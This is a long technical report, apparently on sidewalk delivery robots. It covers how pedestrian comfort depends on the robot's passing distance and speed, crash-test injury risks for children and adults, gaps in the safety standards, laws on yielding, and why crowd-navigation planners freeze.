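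Average comfort rose from 4.12 at 0.5 m to 6.65 at 1.1 m. Beyond 0.9 m, another 10 cm made no significant difference, and neither did the side on which the robot passed. The researchers fitted the ratings with an inverted Gaussian, a curve that starts low, climbs steeply and then flattens out:

C(d) = 1 + a₀ × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

C is comfort and d is the distance between centers. The height a₀, fitted at 5.71, is how far comfort can rise above the scale's minimum of 1, and the width σ sets how much distance that rise takes. The width was about 44 cm when the robot came closer from trial to trial and about 34 cm when it moved farther away, probably because people compared each pass with the previous one. With σ at 39 cm, between those two values, the curve gives a comfort of 4.2 at 0.5 m, 5.0 at 0.6 m, 6.0 at 0.8 m and 6.6 at 1.1 m.

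An extra 10 cm is therefore worth about 0.8 points to someone the robot would otherwise pass at 0.5 m, but only 0.1 points at 1 m, so a planner helps people most by avoiding the closest passes.

Comfort changes gradually with distance, so setting a minimum distance requires choosing an acceptable level of comfort. Neggers and colleagues chose 6, a choice they call arbitrary. That level corresponds to 0.8 m between the centers of the robot and the person, or about 0.36 m between their edges, which is slightly more than pedestrians leave each other.

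In the second experiment, a boxy industrial robot drove at between 0.35 and 1.7 m/s, and either approached people head-on and passed them or overtook them from behind. Usable data came from 21 participants. Comfort generally fell as the robot's speed rose. People were less comfortable being overtaken than being passed head-on, with average ratings of 4.55 and 5.51. The fitted comfort curve for overtaking had a lower peak but about the same width, so extra room did not make up for the robot's coming from behind. The same researchers had earlier tested people standing still, who were also least comfortable when a robot passed behind them, where they could hear it but not see it.

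This matters for sidewalk robots, whose usual limit of 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s) is higher than any speed tested in the experiment. The overtaking result needs some caution because the room was short. At 1.25 m/s the robot often failed to get past, so some participants were rating a robot that stayed just behind them. The robot also drifted about 15 cm to its left, which probably explains why participants seemed to prefer one side.

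Slowing a robot down does not always make people more comfortable. At larger distances, people were less comfortable with the robot at 0.35 m/s, the slowest speed tested, than at 0.8 m/s. They may have disliked waiting for it to finish, or wondered why it was moving so slowly when they knew it could go faster.

### Pedestrians and robots in real crowds

All of these people knew they were in an experiment. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, *Science Advances*, August 2026) analyzes how pedestrians behaved around robots in public. It uses four sets of recordings, in which sensors on the robots logged the positions of everyone nearby. After filtering, the two largest sets contained about 12,000 and 14,000 moving pedestrians.

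To separate reactions to the robot from ordinary walking, the researchers labelled a pedestrian as interacting with the robot when two conditions held at once. First, the robot had to be within a certain angle of the pedestrian's walking direction, which stood in for the pedestrian having noticed it. The limit was 35° when the robot was more than 3 m away, widening to 100° at less than 0.5 m. Second, the gap between them had to be due to shrink to 0.8 m within three seconds if both kept their speed and direction. The label lasted until two seconds after the encounter. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rule to people who came near selected pedestrians in the same recordings.

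People turned and braked about as sharply for robots as for other people, though the researchers had expected them to react more sharply to robots. In the Lausanne recordings, turning rates differed by less than 2° per second and acceleration by less than 0.01 m/s². But people passed moving robots at a greater distance than they passed each other.

| Recordings | Robot's speed | Extra clearance in thin, medium and dense crowds |
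|---|---|---|
| SCAND, around a campus in Austin, Texas | Mostly about 5.4 km/h | 0.23, 0.13 and 0.05 m |
| CrowdBot, pedestrian zones in Lausanne | Up to 4.7 km/h | 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08 m |
| JRDB, a campus in Stanford, California | Mostly stationary | Small and inconsistent |
| SiT, streets and hallways in Seoul | About 2.8 km/h | Too few close passes to say |

"Thin" means a peak of about 0.2 people per square meter around a pedestrian, and "dense" means about 0.8. Each clearance figure is the widest gap between two curves, one showing how close people came to the robot and the other how close they came to each other, so the average pedestrian did not necessarily leave the robot an extra 0.23 m.

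Only the Lausanne robot drove at enough different speeds to test the effect of speed within one set of recordings. For each additional 1 m/s of robot speed, the clearance grew by about 0.4 m in thin and medium crowds and by 0.2 m in dense ones. The pedestrian's speed had much less effect, between 0.03 and 0.11 m for each 1 m/s. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues conclude that people notice a robot early and make small adjustments, which add up to more room without any sudden movement.

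That is plausible, but speed may not be the only cause. The fastest robots also looked the most industrial, and the one in Lausanne was a mobility vehicle with a rider on board. Clearance also depends on how both the person and the robot move. Human operators steered the robots in the SCAND recordings to demonstrate considerate driving, so they may have created part of the 0.23 m.

The labelling rule also misses anyone who reacts early enough. When a robot at 5.4 km/h and a pedestrian at 4.5 km/h walk straight at each other, they close the distance at 2.75 m/s, so the rule applies from about 9 m. Someone who crosses the street 15 m ahead to avoid the robot never counts as interacting with it. The movement analysis also left out moments when a pedestrian was slower than 0.4 m/s, so it shows little about people who stopped to let the robot by. The similar speeds and turns therefore describe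 people who kept walking towards the robot, who may be the people it bothered least. People on a narrow sidewalk also have no room for small early adjustments.

### Moving aside early

If pedestrians settle early how they will pass each other, a robot could do the same. Shiba, Obata and colleagues tested this in *Look Further* (2026) with a delivery robot that Woven by Toyota built for apartment buildings. The robot is 65 cm wide and travels at 0.4 m/s. In a mock hallway 1.6 m wide, it drove down the middle until a person was 8 m away, then moved to the left, the customary side in Japan. The researchers chose 8 m after a pilot with ten people, who found 6 m uncomfortably close. Some of them also found 10 m confusing.

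Forty-two company employees met the robot, but the analysis excludes one who deliberately provoked it. They compared the early lane change with three alternatives in which the robot was already on the left and either kept a constant speed, stopped within 1.2 m of the person, or slowed down at that distance. On a seven-point scale, the early lane change scored 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly better than every alternative. It scored 5.43 for politeness, which was better than slowing down and constant speed but not significantly better than stopping. The lane change did not make people walk faster, though some felt that it did.

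One participant said that seeing the robot recognize them and move away gave them a sense of security. But after its lane change, the robot also drove 20 cm closer to the wall than in the other conditions, which gave people 20 cm more room. On the curve that Neggers and colleagues fitted, increasing the distance between centers from 0.6 to 0.8 m improves the rating by about a point, so the extra space could account for much of the benefit. Repeating the test with equal clearance would separate the effect of seeing the robot move away from the effect of the extra space.

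At a blind corner, participants had no overall favourite among the robot's behaviours. Many barely noticed a difference between them, and the rest disagreed about which they preferred. The robot can't move aside for someone it hasn't detected, and Shiba and colleagues suggest trying lights or sounds there.

The 8 m distance can't simply be copied to a sidewalk either. When a robot moves at 0.4 m/s toward somebody walking at 1.3 m/s, 8 m gives that person nearly five seconds' notice. A robot moving at 2.2 m/s would have to recognize the pedestrian and start moving aside at about 16 m to give the same notice, which is hard to do on a busy street.

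### Distance and comfort can come apart

Distance is a convenient shortcut for judging comfort because robots' cameras and sensors measure it all the time, while asking people how they feel is harder. Using this shortcut means treating a wide berth as a sign of unease and a close pass as a sign of comfort. Some evidence supports it. In *Give me space* (2023), which covers 443 people, comfort rose with distance, and participants were more comfortable with humans than with humanoid robots.

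But people also keep their distance for reasons other than fear. Walters and colleagues watched 131 children, who came in groups, choose where to stand around a stationary robot. The children stood 1.73 m away on average, which the researchers acknowledge may just have been a good place to see it from. The adults who went very close may not have seen the robot as a social being.

People may also keep their distance from a robot out of politeness. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), people stopped 48 cm from the robot on average, close to the usual distance between humans in similar tests. Those who found the robot more human-like stayed further away, as we would expect if they were applying the manners they use with people.

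Neggers and colleagues tracked how far participants moved away from the robot's path and found that this didn't help predict comfort ratings once they had accounted for distance, speed and the other conditions. People may step aside without minding, or keep to their path even though they are uncomfortable.

A close pass can be just as misleading, because people in a crowd may want as much room as anyone else but have no way to get it. In the SCAND recordings, the extra clearance shrank from 0.23 m in sparse crowds to 0.05 m in dense ones. A company that took close passes as proof of acceptance would conclude that people accepted its robots most in dense crowds, where they are hardest to avoid.

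Stress may also affect how much room people want. In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022) had a factory robot approach 72 people in spaces of different sizes, with and without a distracting mental task. The size of the space and the task didn't directly change the distance people found comfortable, but both made people feel more tense and less in control, and people who felt that way wanted more room. Someone hurrying for a bus through roadworks may therefore need more space than the same person on a quiet Sunday.

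### Who needs more room

The distance people prefer to keep from a stranger varies considerably by country. In a 2017 comparison, it was under 90 cm in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria and over 120 cm in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia. The ranking may differ for robots, and preferences also vary within a city. But a company that moves a fleet to another country shouldn't assume that the old settings will suit people there.

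Evidence on age is mixed. Older people in an experiment by Torta, Cuijpers and Juola stopped a small humanoid at 1.6 to 1.8 m, much further away than most adults did in other studies. Yet in the standing experiments from Neggers's group, older participants gave slightly higher comfort ratings. The children around the PeopleBot kept well back, but they were in groups and the robot was not moving. These studies provide little evidence about toddlers who run towards a moving robot.

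A robot's height also significantly affected how close people were comfortable being to it in a user study that compared three heights. Eye level may matter too, since a robot that comes up to an adult's waist can be level with a small child's face, but these experiments did not test that.

People get used to robots fairly quickly. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites earlier work in which comfortable distances shrank over the first one or two sessions, and Leichtmann and colleagues also saw them shrink with experience. The change may not be permanent. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* found signs that distances were linked to the robot's malfunctions, perhaps because people then trusted it less.

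If a company let its robots pass more closely after a few months in a neighbourhood because people had become used to them, the change would at best suit the regulars. Sidewalks also have visitors and small children who may be encountering a robot for the first time, and the robot cannot distinguish them from the regulars.

### A rule for a 2 m sidewalk

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide meets a pedestrian 0.5 m wide on a sidewalk 2 m across, and its planner treats a 1.2 m clearance around the pedestrian as a hard constraint. Even if they keep to opposite edges, the gap between them is only 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9 m, so the constraint forbids the robot to pass. Stopping doesn't restore the clearance, because the pedestrian still has to walk by within 0.9 m. If the robot stops in the middle, a rule meant to give people more room leaves the pedestrian only 0.7 m to squeeze through on either side.

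A more workable rule ties the clearance to the robot's speed:

g = 0.3 + k × v

Here g is the clearance in meters between the robot's edge and the person's, and v is the robot's speed in meters per second. The starting value of 0.3 m is roughly what pedestrians leave each other. The factor k comes from the Lausanne recordings and is 0.4 in thin and medium crowds and 0.2 in dense ones. The sidewalk must be at least 1.1 m + g wide to fit the robot, the pedestrian and the clearance.

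| Robot's speed | Clearance in a thin or medium crowd | Sidewalk width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m | 1.8 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.9 m | 2.0 m |
| 2.2 m/s | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| Any speed, with the fixed bubble | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |

On the 2 m sidewalk, the robot can now pass at up to 1.5 m/s if it keeps to the edge. On a 1.6 m sidewalk it has to slow to 0.5 m/s, and at 1.4 m or less it should pull over and let the pedestrian go by. At the robot's top speed of 2.2 m/s, the formula gives almost exactly 1.2 m, so the fixed bubble is about right at that speed in an open space and too large at lower speeds. The values for 1.5 and 2.2 m/s are extrapolations, because the Lausanne robot never exceeded 1.3 m/s. At 0.35 m/s, Pepper's speed in the first corridor experiment, the formula gives a clearance of 0.44 m, which those participants would have rated at about 6.3 out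 of 7.

The factor k is smaller in dense crowds because people there could not leave more room, which doesn't show that they wanted less. With only the smaller factor, the rule would let a robot drive through a packed crowd at 2.2 m/s with a clearance of just 0.74 m. The rule should therefore also cap the speed, for example at 0.5 m/s wherever there are more than 0.6 people per square meter, which is about five people on a stretch of sidewalk 4 m long and 2 m wide. At that speed the clearance is 0.4 m, and people have time to react.

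Overtaking needs its own rule because, even with more room, people were less comfortable being overtaken than meeting a robot they could see coming. On a narrow sidewalk, the robot should stay well behind the pedestrian at walking pace until it reaches a wider place to pass. A wheelchair user needs a wider clear path than the 0.5 m assumed here for a pedestrian. The robot may also need to travel more slowly than comfort requires so that it can stop in time.

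The value of k comes from one robot carrying a rider in one Swiss city. A company that adopts the formula should refit it using comfort ratings from people its own robots have passed, and should also ask people who crossed the street to avoid the robots.

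## How badly can a slow robot hurt someone?

A robot that leaves people enough room to feel comfortable may still be unable to stop for a child who steps in front of it. Even a light, slow robot can break a bone or knock someone over.

### How the injuries happen

The most obvious danger is a direct blow. A low bumper hits an adult in the shin, while the front of a taller robot can reach a small child's chest or head. People can also fall when a robot hits them or when they trip over one. Much of the injury then comes from hitting the ground, so even a very slow or stationary robot can seriously hurt someone.

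Robots can also crush people. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) lists cases such as a robot pressing someone against a wall, rolling over a foot, or catching a coat and dragging its wearer. When a wheel rolls over a foot, weight matters more than speed. A 45 kg robot on six wheels puts about 7.5 kg on each, but a robot as heavy as Knightscope's 136 kg K5 would put 34 kg on each of four wheels, more than twice the weight of a typical three-year-old.

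People can also be injured when someone else tries to avoid a robot, as when the bus driver braked in Tallinn. On a busy sidewalk, a robot that stops abruptly can make the people behind it collide. Salvini and colleagues suggest that in a dense crowd, a robot pushing softly against someone might be safer than one that stops. Nobody has shown this with injury data, and a robot that slows down early will seldom have to choose between the two.

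### Energy and stopping distance

A moving robot's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 45 kg robot at 5 miles per hour (2.24 m/s) carries about 112 joules, about as much as an 11 kg suitcase dropped from 1 m.

A robot's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is its deceleration. At 2.24 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.67 m before the brakes act and another 1.25 m while braking, or about 1.9 m in all.

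| Robot | Speed | Energy | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 kg | 2.24 m/s | 112 J | 1.9 m |
| 45 kg | 1.12 m/s | 28 J | 0.65 m |
| 60 kg, with 15 kg of cargo | 2.24 m/s | 150 J | 2.3 m |
| 60 kg, with 15 kg of cargo | 1.12 m/s | 38 J | 0.75 m |

Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter and the stopping distance to about a third. The figures for the loaded robot assume that its brakes produce the same force as they do without cargo, so its deceleration falls to 1.5 m/s². If tire grip limits braking instead, the cargo adds energy but hardly any stopping distance.

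Suppose a child steps out 1 m ahead of the empty robot and stands still. If the robot is travelling at full speed, it slows to 1.9 m/s before it hits the child, but at half speed it stops 35 cm short.

If the robot hits a 15 kg child at its full speed of 2.24 m/s, at most a quarter of its 112 joules of kinetic energy goes into deforming the child's body and the bumper. Most of the rest remains as motion, and the child is thrown backward at 1.7 m/s or more. If the child's back is against a wall, the child can't move backward, so the child, the robot and the wall have to absorb all 112 joules.

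### What the crash tests found

The most relevant evidence comes from Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. At a Swiss car-testing center, they drove Qolo, a mobility device for people who cannot use their legs, along a rail into crash-test dummies. Qolo weighed 60 kg without a rider, about as much as a large delivery robot, and 133 kg with a dummy on board. The child dummy weighed 15 kg and was about 1.05 m tall, the size of a child aged three to five. The adult dummy represented an average American man.

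The researchers recorded 14 impacts to the child's head, chest or lower legs, and five to the adult's lower legs. The impact speeds were about 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. Sensors measured acceleration in the head, tension in the neck, compression of the chest and force on the shin. The researchers used methods from car safety to convert these readings into probabilities of injury.

| Injury | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | At 3.1 m/s |
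|---|---|---|---|
| Serious head injury, child | No significant risk | No significant risk | 14% |
| Serious neck injury, child | No significant risk | No significant risk | 20% |
| Serious chest injury, child, 60 kg robot | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% |
| Serious chest injury, child, 133 kg robot | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Shin fracture, adult | 8% | 15% | 33% |

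In European car tests, a 5% chance of serious injury earns the top rating and 20% is the most that testers accept. The child's chest results at 3.1 m/s are well above both. The same scale counts a shin fracture as only a moderate injury, so the adult fared better than the child, even though the adult's risk began at a lower speed. The adult results are for an average man. Paez-Granados and Billard cite a fracture risk 1.89 times as high for women over 70, which would raise the 8% risk at 1.0 m/s to about 15%.

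The speed of 3.1 m/s is how fast the robot and the person approach each other, so the robot itself can be moving more slowly. A robot travelling at 2.24 m/s and a child walking towards it at 1.1 m/s approach each other at 3.3 m/s, which is faster than in any of the tests.

Falls were dangerous at every speed. In seven of the 14 child tests, and in one of the three in which the adult dummy fell, hitting the concrete would more likely than not have caused a serious head injury. The tests show how bad a fall can be, but not how often a robot would cause one. Unlike a dummy, a healthy adult might put out their hands and take a step to recover their balance, but a toddler or a frail person might not.

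The researchers also fitted a computer model to the head impacts to vary the speed, mass and material. For children aged 3 to 12, the chance of a skull fracture reached 5% at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. Above 20 kg, the robot's mass made little difference. In a short blow, the child's head moves almost independently of the body, and at 2.7 kg it is so light compared with the robot that it gets nearly the same jolt from a 20 kg robot as from a 60 kg one. Making a robot a few kilograms lighter therefore won't make head impacts safe, although a lighter robot is still less likely to crush someone.

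All these percentages are rough. There is little injury data for children, so the researchers scaled adult values to a child's body. They also mounted a flat nylon plate on the robot to strike the dummies, but a real robot's shell may be softer or have a sharper edge.

Salvini and colleagues describe earlier tests with dummies of six- and ten-year-olds, which found low injury risks from robots of 80 to 200 kg at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s. These findings fit the Swiss results at low speed. No later published crash test appears to cover a commercial delivery robot hitting a pedestrian dummy. Testing the robots now on sidewalks, with their own bumpers and at their permitted speeds, would cost little compared with running a fleet.

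### Limits made for factory workers

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure with which a factory robot may touch a person working beside it. The limits are based on pain thresholds and vary by body part. They are meant for trained workers who expect the robot, so they can't be applied directly to bystanders on sidewalks.

Body weight is one reason the limits don't transfer. Suppose a robot pushes someone with 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds. The push changes an 81.5 kg adult's speed by about 0.4 m/s, and the adult can recover with half a step. It changes a 15 kg child's speed by 2 m/s, which will probably knock the child over, even if the contact itself doesn't hurt.

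A child's bones and organs also respond differently from an adult's, and the robot hits different parts of the body. ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025) covers contact with the body only up to the shoulders. That may be enough for a low robot among adults, but it leaves out blows to a toddler's head. iTeh Standards' *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts*, a summary of a document on how to measure contact, also leaves out falls.

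*Robotics* (2025), the current industrial standard from the international standards body ISO, excludes places that the public, people of all ages or non-working adults can access.

### The service robot standard and its gaps

Robots outside factories have their own safety standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, covers "personal care robots", such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. Manufacturers who follow it reduce hazards through safe design, protective measures and information for use. That information does little for bystanders because they never see the manual.

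Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that this edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and that it implicitly treats a public place as having the same hazards as a home or an office. They identify three differences: crowds, social norms about distance and movement, and people who misbehave around robots. A robot that stops safely in an empty hallway may cause a pile-up if it stops in a crowded station, and it may tip over if teenagers push it.

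A revision is well advanced. ISO's draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to professional service robots. It has clauses on collisions, speed control and sensing, and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. But its list of main changes includes cybersecurity, elevators and wearable robots, and does not mention any of the three gaps.

In June 2026, ISO still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar notice from the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition, so the revision may be published soon or may already have been.

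Even the new edition may not apply to most delivery robots. The 2024 draft sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, and it excludes "autonomous driving cargo e-transporters", which have a separate draft standard from IEC, ISO's counterpart for electrical equipment. *Safety requirements and test methods for autonomous cargo e-transporters* (2025) covers public roads and places such as shopping malls and airports. As of April 2026, it had also not yet received final approval. A city that asks whether a delivery robot "meets ISO 13482" should therefore also ask which edition the company means and whether that edition covers the robot.

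### Safer designs and what they cost

The most useful change is to make the robot's speed depend on its distance from people. The robot must be able to stop before it reaches them, even if they are walking towards it. If d is the distance to the person and u is the person's speed, the robot's speed v has to satisfy:

vt + v²/2a + u(t + v/a) ≤ d

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks in the meantime. With the same delay and braking as before, the highest safe speeds are:

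| Distance to the person | Person standing still | Child walking towards the robot at 1.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.94 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.49 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.24 m/s (top speed) | 1.39 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.24 m/s | 1.98 m/s |
| 3.5 m | 2.24 m/s | 2.24 m/s |

This can be much stricter than a rule based on comfort. The clearance rule for a thin crowd lets a robot pass 0.7 m from an adult at 1 m/s, but if a child at that distance might turn into its path, the robot should slow to about 0.4 m/s. Paez-Granados and Billard suggest that robots recognize children and elderly people and take more care around them. Because software will sometimes misidentify people, the robot should treat doubtful cases as children. Mistaking a short adult for a child delays the robot by a few seconds, while mistaking a child for an adult could injure the child.

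A soft front can reduce injuries when braking fails. In the same researchers' model, a rubber surface lowered the head injury score by up to 93% compared with nylon. The full 93% reduction would lower the child's score at 3.1 m/s from 549 to about 40, slightly below the score for the nylon plate at 1.5 m/s. The researchers propose testing robot surfaces much as inspectors test playgrounds, with a maximum score of 500. But a soft front doesn't justify driving faster, because it can't cushion a fall onto concrete.

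Contact detection works too late to reduce the force of the first impact. The head injury score covers 15 milliseconds, in which a robot braking at 2 m/s² slows by only 0.03 m/s. Contact detection is useful for preventing what can follow, such as a second impact or a wheel rolling over a foot, so the sensors must be able to detect contact with even a toddler. Salvini and colleagues found little research on how mobile robots should react after a collision.

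Low-speed zones are useful where the robot may not see a person in time, for example at a blind corner, a building entrance or a school gate. They work even when the sensors miss someone, because the robot is already moving slowly.

It is uncertain how much these measures would delay deliveries. *Behavior of a Person-Following Robot in Pedestrian Environments* notes that research on how delivery robots perform among pedestrians is still limited. But simple assumptions allow a rough estimate. At 2.24 m/s, a robot covers 1 km in about 7 minutes 26 seconds.

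| Measure | Assumption for each kilometer | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down near people | 20 encounters, each with 5 m at 1 m/s | About 70 s |
| Low-speed zones | 200 m at half speed | About 90 s |
| Contact detection | One false alarm every 10 km, with a one-minute check by a remote operator | 6 s |
| Soft front | No change in speed | None |
| Half speed everywhere, for comparison | 1.12 m/s throughout | 7 min 26 s |

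The first figure includes the time spent slowing down and speeding up again. Together, the four measures add less than three minutes, while halving the speed everywhere adds more than seven. The soft front costs money and may reduce battery life, but it adds no delivery time, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. Slowing down near people causes longer delays on busy streets, where 60 encounters per kilometer would add about three and a half minutes. That gives the company a reason to send its robots along quieter streets, where they would also have fewer chances to injure someone.

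## Who must give way, and what happens if the robot always does?

A robot that slows down near people is less likely to hurt them, but when their paths meet, either the robot or the person still has to go first. Laws that allow robots on sidewalks generally give pedestrians the right of way. In practice, the robots often stop and the people walk around them, so both make way.

### What the law asks of a robot

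Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 classifies delivery robots as pedestrians and gives them the same rights, with a few exceptions. The state transportation department (PennDOT) lists these in *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. In pedestrian areas, a robot must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists. On roads, it must travel in the direction of traffic, and it may sometimes use a travel lane. Taken literally, the yielding rule requires two robots that meet to yield to each other, because each counts as a pedestrian.

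The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026), which both chambers passed, gives robots the rights and duties of "a pedestrian or bicyclist in the same circumstances", except for duties that would "unreasonably burden" the robot's operation. The duty to yield to other traffic, or not to obstruct it, is in a separate clause, so a company probably couldn't avoid it by calling it a burden. But the bill doesn't specify when a robot counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, which matters on paths that pedestrians and cyclists share. It also forbids robots to interfere "unreasonably" with pedestrians, but doesn't define how much interference is reasonable. A 2026 bill in the Kentucky Legislature describes robots' rights and duties in nearly the same words.

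Since April 2023, Japan has applied pedestrian rules to small delivery robots, which must make way for people on foot and travel no faster than 6 km/h. Estonia created a separate category for delivery robots in its traffic law in 2017, also with a limit of 6 km/h. Toronto's city council voted in December 2021 to keep the robots off sidewalks, largely because of concerns about disabled and older people, so the city doesn't need to define yielding for sidewalk robots. Louisiana law currently lets local governments ban the robots, but House Bill 606 would limit those governments to regulating them.

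The American texts require a robot to yield but don't specify what yielding involves. The idea of yielding comes from road junctions, where stopping is enough because it leaves the other person's path clear. On a sidewalk, a robot that stops may still be in the way.

| Encounter | If the robot just stops | What yielding would require |
|---|---|---|
| Paths cross | The person walks on, if the robot stops short of their path | Stopping early enough |
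| Head-on, with room to pass | The person may have to go around | Moving to one edge |
| Head-on, too narrow to pass | Neither can continue | Backing up, or waiting beforehand at a wider place |
| Robot behind a slower person | The person walks on | Staying behind until there is room |
| People standing in a line | Nobody has to move, if the robot keeps its distance | Going around the line |

Pennsylvania's law is much more exact about equipment. The section in Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* allows robots up to 32 inches (0.81 m) wide. On a sidewalk 1.5 m wide, such a robot leaves at most 0.69 m, too little for a wheelchair that needs 0.9 m. The robot can therefore meet every equipment rule and still have to leave that sidewalk to yield to the wheelchair.

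A workable definition would be that a robot has yielded if the other person can carry on without stopping, turning back or stepping off the sidewalk. This allows the small sideways adjustments that pedestrians make for each other, and an inspector could check compliance from video.

### Who gives way in practice

The most detailed count comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship had about 30 robots on campus. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed ten sites over five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video for moments when a robot and a person crossed the same spot within about five seconds of each other.

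They measured each encounter by its post-encroachment time, the time between the first party leaving the shared spot and the second arriving. They called an encounter a dangerous conflict if this time was 1.5 seconds or less, and a moderate one if it was longer than that but no more than 3 seconds. Two reviewers timed each encounter and watched it again together if their times differed by more than a second.

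They found 201 encounters, of which 169 involved pedestrians and 23 involved cyclists. The average traffic at the sites implies that the cameras recorded about 3,000 robot passes, so roughly one pass in 15 led to an encounter. Forty encounters were dangerous conflicts, all but two involving pedestrians. In 12 cases the post-encroachment time was zero, which means that the robot hit the person or part of the person's body was directly above it.

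| Pedestrian's reaction | Robot reached the spot first | Pedestrian reached the spot first |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved | 51 | 54 |
| Stopped, slowed down or sped up | 6 | 2 |
| None | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 95 | 74 |

Pedestrians changed what they were doing in 113 of the 169 encounters, or 67%. The robots reacted in roughly 60% of encounters, a figure calculated by subtracting the pedestrians' reactions from the totals for both parties. The robots mostly stopped or slowed down, and they swerved in fewer than one encounter in ten. Pedestrians swerved in 62% of encounters and stopped in only three. When a robot stops in somebody's path, its operator may think it has yielded, while the pedestrian sees an obstacle to walk around.

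Timing alone can make pedestrians look confident when they don't react. When the robot reached the spot first and the conflict was dangerous, half of the pedestrians did nothing, perhaps because they had not seen the robot. The count also leaves out people who changed course early enough to stay more than five seconds away, and encounters that people started on purpose.

Conflicts depended heavily on where the robots drove. The worst site, where three paths met, had 55 encounters with pedestrians, 14 of them dangerous. Another site, about 6 m wide with no junctions, had more than three times as many pedestrians but no encounters, although it also had fewer robots. Conflicts were less severe when the robot and the person were travelling in opposite directions, probably because they could see each other coming. A company could avoid many conflicts by sending its robots along wide, straight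 paths, without changing how they yield.

In San José, California, students watched robots from the company Kiwibot for 12 hours in October 2021, mostly downtown but also in a crowded shopping mall. Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports that people tended to move around the robots or change direction, and that the reverse was "far less common". The robots stopped often and started again seemingly at random, so people could not tell what they would do next. The robots hit nobody, though there were some close calls. Kiwibot helped with the logistics of the study and could have influenced what the students saw, but the findings were not favorable to the company.

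For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues analyzed 117 TikTok videos and counted 20 people who changed their path for a robot and eight who stopped. One person stepped into a driveway to let a robot pass, and two stepped onto a lawn. In another video, an older woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around. These counts can't be turned into rates, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "delivery robot lost", and people seldom post videos of a robot passing without trouble.

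People in Seoul routinely yield to the robots, but the two papers on the city give no counts. The researchers spent a week at each of two sites, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* reports that the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. Cheon and Shin found that many pedestrians in the business district were looking at their phones and noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment, which led to abrupt stops and near-collisions. Both papers have the same authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

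Stopping can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* analyzes six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport. In one scene, a robot halts in front of a couple and a mother with a child, who stop as well. When they start to walk around it a few seconds later, the robot sets off into the mother's path, and she has to pull the child along to get past. The robot had not stopped to let them go first, though it looked that way. A robot that stops for somebody should therefore stay still until that person has passed, or show clearly that it is about to move.

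### Why a cautious robot freezes

Some of these halts may come from how a planner predicts people's movements. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a person could usually get through.

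Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide is travelling along a path 4 m wide, and two pedestrians are walking towards it, one 1 m from the left edge and the other 1 m from the right.

1. The planner predicts where each pedestrian will go, without considering how they might react to the robot or to each other.
2. The further ahead it looks, the less certain it is. Say it adds a margin of 0.2 m on each side of a person for every second.
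3. One second ahead, each pedestrian takes up 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 m. That leaves a gap of 1.1 m between them, which is wide enough for the robot.
4. Four seconds ahead, each takes up 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1 m. Together they fill the whole path, so the planner finds no safe way through and the robot stops.

Better predictions help a robot avoid freezing when there are few people. But Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would otherwise walk. Suppose two friends walk side by side on a sidewalk 2 m wide, with gaps of about 0.3 m between them and on either side, all too narrow for the robot. If the friends moved over together, they would leave it about 1 m, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this.

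Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. In simplified form:

P(r, h₁, …, hₙ) ∝ ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) × p(r) × p(h₁) × … × p(hₙ)

Here r is a possible path for the robot, and h₁ to hₙ are possible paths for the n people nearby. Each p is the probability of a path considered by itself. The factor ψ is close to 1 if everybody stays well apart and close to 0 if any two would be in nearly the same place at the same moment. Without ψ, the formula would predict each person's path separately. Including ψ makes combinations in which the friends move over and the robot passes likely, because they avoid a collision and require only a small detour.

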